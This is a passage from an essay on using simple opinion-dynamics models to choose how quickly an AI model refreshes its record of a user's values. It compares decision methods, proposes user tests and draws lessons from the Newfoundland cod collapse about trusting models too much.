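| Linear pull | Slow | 0.36 |
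| Bounded confidence | Fast | 0.04 |
| Repulsion | Fast | 0.18 |

The largest regret is now 0.18 for the slow refresh and 0.36 for the fast one. If the rules are equally likely, the slow refresh keeps Ana an average of 0.107 behind the harmful change, compared with 0.060 for the fast one. The slow refresh is now the better choice by both methods, although nothing about the assistant or its user has changed.

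A simple vote among the rules would still pick the fast refresh, by two to one. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* (Probert, Nicol and colleagues, 2022) argues for this kind of voting. In its example, a decision-maker should take action 1 if the outcome is below 25 and action 2 otherwise. Four models give 0, 200, 10 and 20. Three of these results point to action 1, but the one extreme result raises the average to 57.5, which points to action 2. The paper proposes ranking the options within each model and then combining the rankings as in an election, which also avoids adding up numbers that may not mean the same thing.

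In their two case studies, on Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease, every voting method chose the same intervention as averaging. Here, voting and averaging choose different options. Voting seems the wrong choice because all three rules measure lag on the same scale, and a vote would treat a margin of 0.04 as equal to one of 0.36. Voting would be better for models whose outputs can't be compared.

A developer usually won't know whether a change is harmful. If the rules are equally likely, and a unit of lag matters as much in a good change as in a bad one, the fast refresh remains better unless the chance of harm is above 77%. The simulation can't determine how those two kinds of lag should be weighted. Someone who thinks avoiding harmful change matters ten times as much as keeping up with good change would switch to the slow refresh at a chance of harm of about one in four.

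The protection is also temporary. Under linear pull, the slow refresh delays Ana's adoption of harmful values by 220 steps, and the fast refresh delays it by 40. A developer might do better to set different refresh speeds for different values. For example, Ana could let the assistant update quickly on her taste in news but ask it to check with her before revising anything about privacy. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for the assistant's pull probably doesn't apply equally to all of a person's values, and the same may well be true of a single refresh speed.

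### The observation that would reverse the choice

Giving half the users a slow refresh and half a fast one would be a poor test of which group ends up further behind, because the difference between them develops slowly. Under linear pull, if everyone starts level with the world, the slow group is 0.068 behind after 50 steps and the fast group 0.054, which is about 4% of the eventual difference.

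Under bounded confidence, the same experiment would mislead, because the slow refresh looks worse and worse until Ana starts ignoring the old record after about 220 steps.

In a quicker test, the assistant could base some of its suggestions to a random group of consenting users on its old records of them. Suppose an old record is 0.2 away from a user's present values, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Under linear pull, she would move a tenth of a point towards the record in one step. Under repulsion, she would move half as far in the other direction, and under bounded confidence with a limit below 0.2, she wouldn't move. If people's answers vary by about a point between surveys for other reasons, an 80% chance of detecting the tenth-of-a-point shift would require about 1,600 people in each group.

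A developer who thinks the world is changing for the better would reverse the choice if users followed suggestions based on recent records and ignored those based on old ones. The developer should write down this condition before running the test, along with how small a response counts as ignoring a suggestion, because afterwards almost any result can look like support for the speed already in use.

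The test has to measure individuals, because a rule can match a population's average without being the rule that its members follow. Savcisens and colleagues fitted simple rules to their groups of language-model agents. A rule that used only an agent's current belief and the overall mix of beliefs reproduced the level of consensus very closely in every scenario. In mixed groups, however, knowing which agent it was improved predictions of that agent's final belief.

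### How a model came to outrank the fishermen

Tomašev and colleagues call their kind of model an "epistemic bridge" between a worry about society and a simulation with language-model agents, which needs more computation. They see it as a way to find the settings where risks concentrate, but add that no simulation can replace studying real adoption. CECAN's *agent based modelling for evaluation*, a briefing from a British centre for policy evaluation, is more positive, calling agent-based modelling "ideally suited to policy applications".

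There are good reasons to accept the modest version of this view. The equations take an afternoon to explore, and a developer without them would still be relying on unstated assumptions about users. But where the risks concentrate also depends on the rule. With linear pull, the slowest refresh rate is the most dangerous, but with bounded confidence and a limit of 0.1, the most dangerous rate is just above 0.02. A team that used only the linear model to choose its expensive simulations could spend its budget on the wrong ones.

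Others worry about what happens once an organisation starts using a model. *Using agent-based simulation to inform policy* (Edmonds and ní Aodha, 2019) begins with the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador. As the fishery grew, its management came to depend on estimates of how many fish there were and predictions of how many could be caught. For much of the 1980s, the official models showed the stock growing, and investment continued.

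Inshore fishermen repeatedly disputed these figures. Several commissions investigated their concerns, but the model assessments supported the optimistic view, and the commissions misjudged the state of the stock. In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the cod stock by as much as a factor of two. A review the next year criticised scientists for overconfidence in predictions based on short and unreliable data. On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, banned cod fishing off the coast, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day.

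Researchers still give different explanations for the collapse, including overfishing, environmental conditions and poor management. Edmonds and ní Aodha side with those who think the models played a central part. One of them, the sociologist Alan Finlayson, argued that scientists and officials had become so committed to the idea of a recovering stock that they read it back into the models. If that is right, better equations alone wouldn't have saved the fishery. The fishermen had evidence that the stock was in trouble, but it counted for less because it wasn't in a form the models could use.

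An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. In the assistant model, Ana keeps using her assistant even when it holds her back. A team that tracked usage would therefore think the product was working well, and might dismiss complaints from users who felt stuck as anecdotes.

Edmonds and ní Aodha think most agent-based models can't predict the effects of a policy well enough to compare options. They suggest using the models to discover ways a policy could go wrong. To demonstrate, they evolved an artificial ecosystem of plants, plant-eaters and predators, then ran it 20 times at each of several levels of fishing. The average catch was highest at 50 fish per step. But at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one run, so a manager who looked only at the average catch would have chosen a policy that risked wiping out the fish.

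Their aim is to warn managers about outcomes they hadn't planned for and to work out in advance which measurements would give the earliest sign of them, not to claim that real seas behave like this. This is a sensible use of a toy model, but with enough models nearly any policy can go wrong in one of them, and a list of possible disasters doesn't show which deserve money and attention. Rankings and regrets can help with that, as long as the people using them remember that the list of rules is incomplete.

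The critique is strongest on values. Edmonds and ní Aodha point out that a technical model can make a political disagreement look factual. In the assistant model, a chart of "maladaptation" would look like a measurement, although it rests on a decision about which way people ought to change. Publicly reversing that decision, as in the calculation about harmful change, makes the decision harder to hide.

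### When a toy model should count, and for which decisions

A toy model deserves some weight in a decision about an AI system if it meets these conditions:

- Its options correspond to things the developer can change. "Lower α" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't name a particular change to the product.
- The ranking holds under every credible updating rule, or the developer knows which rule reverses it and how likely that rule would have to be.
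- The people affected can see what the model counts as a good outcome, and what happens to the ranking if they disagree.
- Someone can measure the quantity on which the choice depends.
- Other evidence, including complaints from users, can overrule it.

Edmonds and ní Aodha cite research suggesting that people further from a model's development may trust it more than they should. An engineer who solves the equations and puts "fast refresh recommended" on a slide for executives also needs to write there that bounded confidence reverses the result, because the executives won't otherwise know.

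By these standards, toy models can already support several decisions:

| Decision | What the models support | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What to monitor | The gap between the assistant's record and what users say when asked afresh | The record closing a fixed share of the gap at each step |
| What to test first | How users respond to suggestions based on records of different ages | The response deciding between the options |
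| Which refresh speed to start with | Fast instead of slow | The change in the world being welcome |
| How to reduce double counting by a shared adviser | Keeping what users found out for themselves separate from what the adviser told them | A technical way of separating the two |

The last row shows that a developer can sometimes avoid the disagreement between models by finding a better option. Separating the two kinds of evidence prevents lock-in if users add precisions and has almost no effect on their accuracy if they average.

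Keeping a choice reversible is worthwhile when the models disagree and a test could settle which is right. *Control fast or control smart*, a review of how to manage invading diseases, describes studies that use real options, an idea from finance that places a value on being able to wait and learn more. For an assistant, this could mean keeping dated copies of the record, letting users restore an earlier one, and introducing a new refresh speed to some communities before others.

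However, reversing a setting may not reverse its effect on people. When Gauthier and colleagues switched off X's algorithm, users kept following the accounts it had led them to. The developer should therefore check that the effect fades after undoing the change, and be slower to extend the change if it doesn't.

Toy models can't yet support a numerical limit, such as a maximum α, a minimum λ or a safe level of reliance on AI. For example, the figures in the table of refresh speeds depend on how fast the world changes, how quickly users learn, how different a view they will listen to and how long a time step lasts, and nobody has measured any of these for people with AI assistants. Under bounded confidence, a regulator who required λ to be at least 0.025, as a cautious compromise between slow and fast, would have picked the worst speed in the table.
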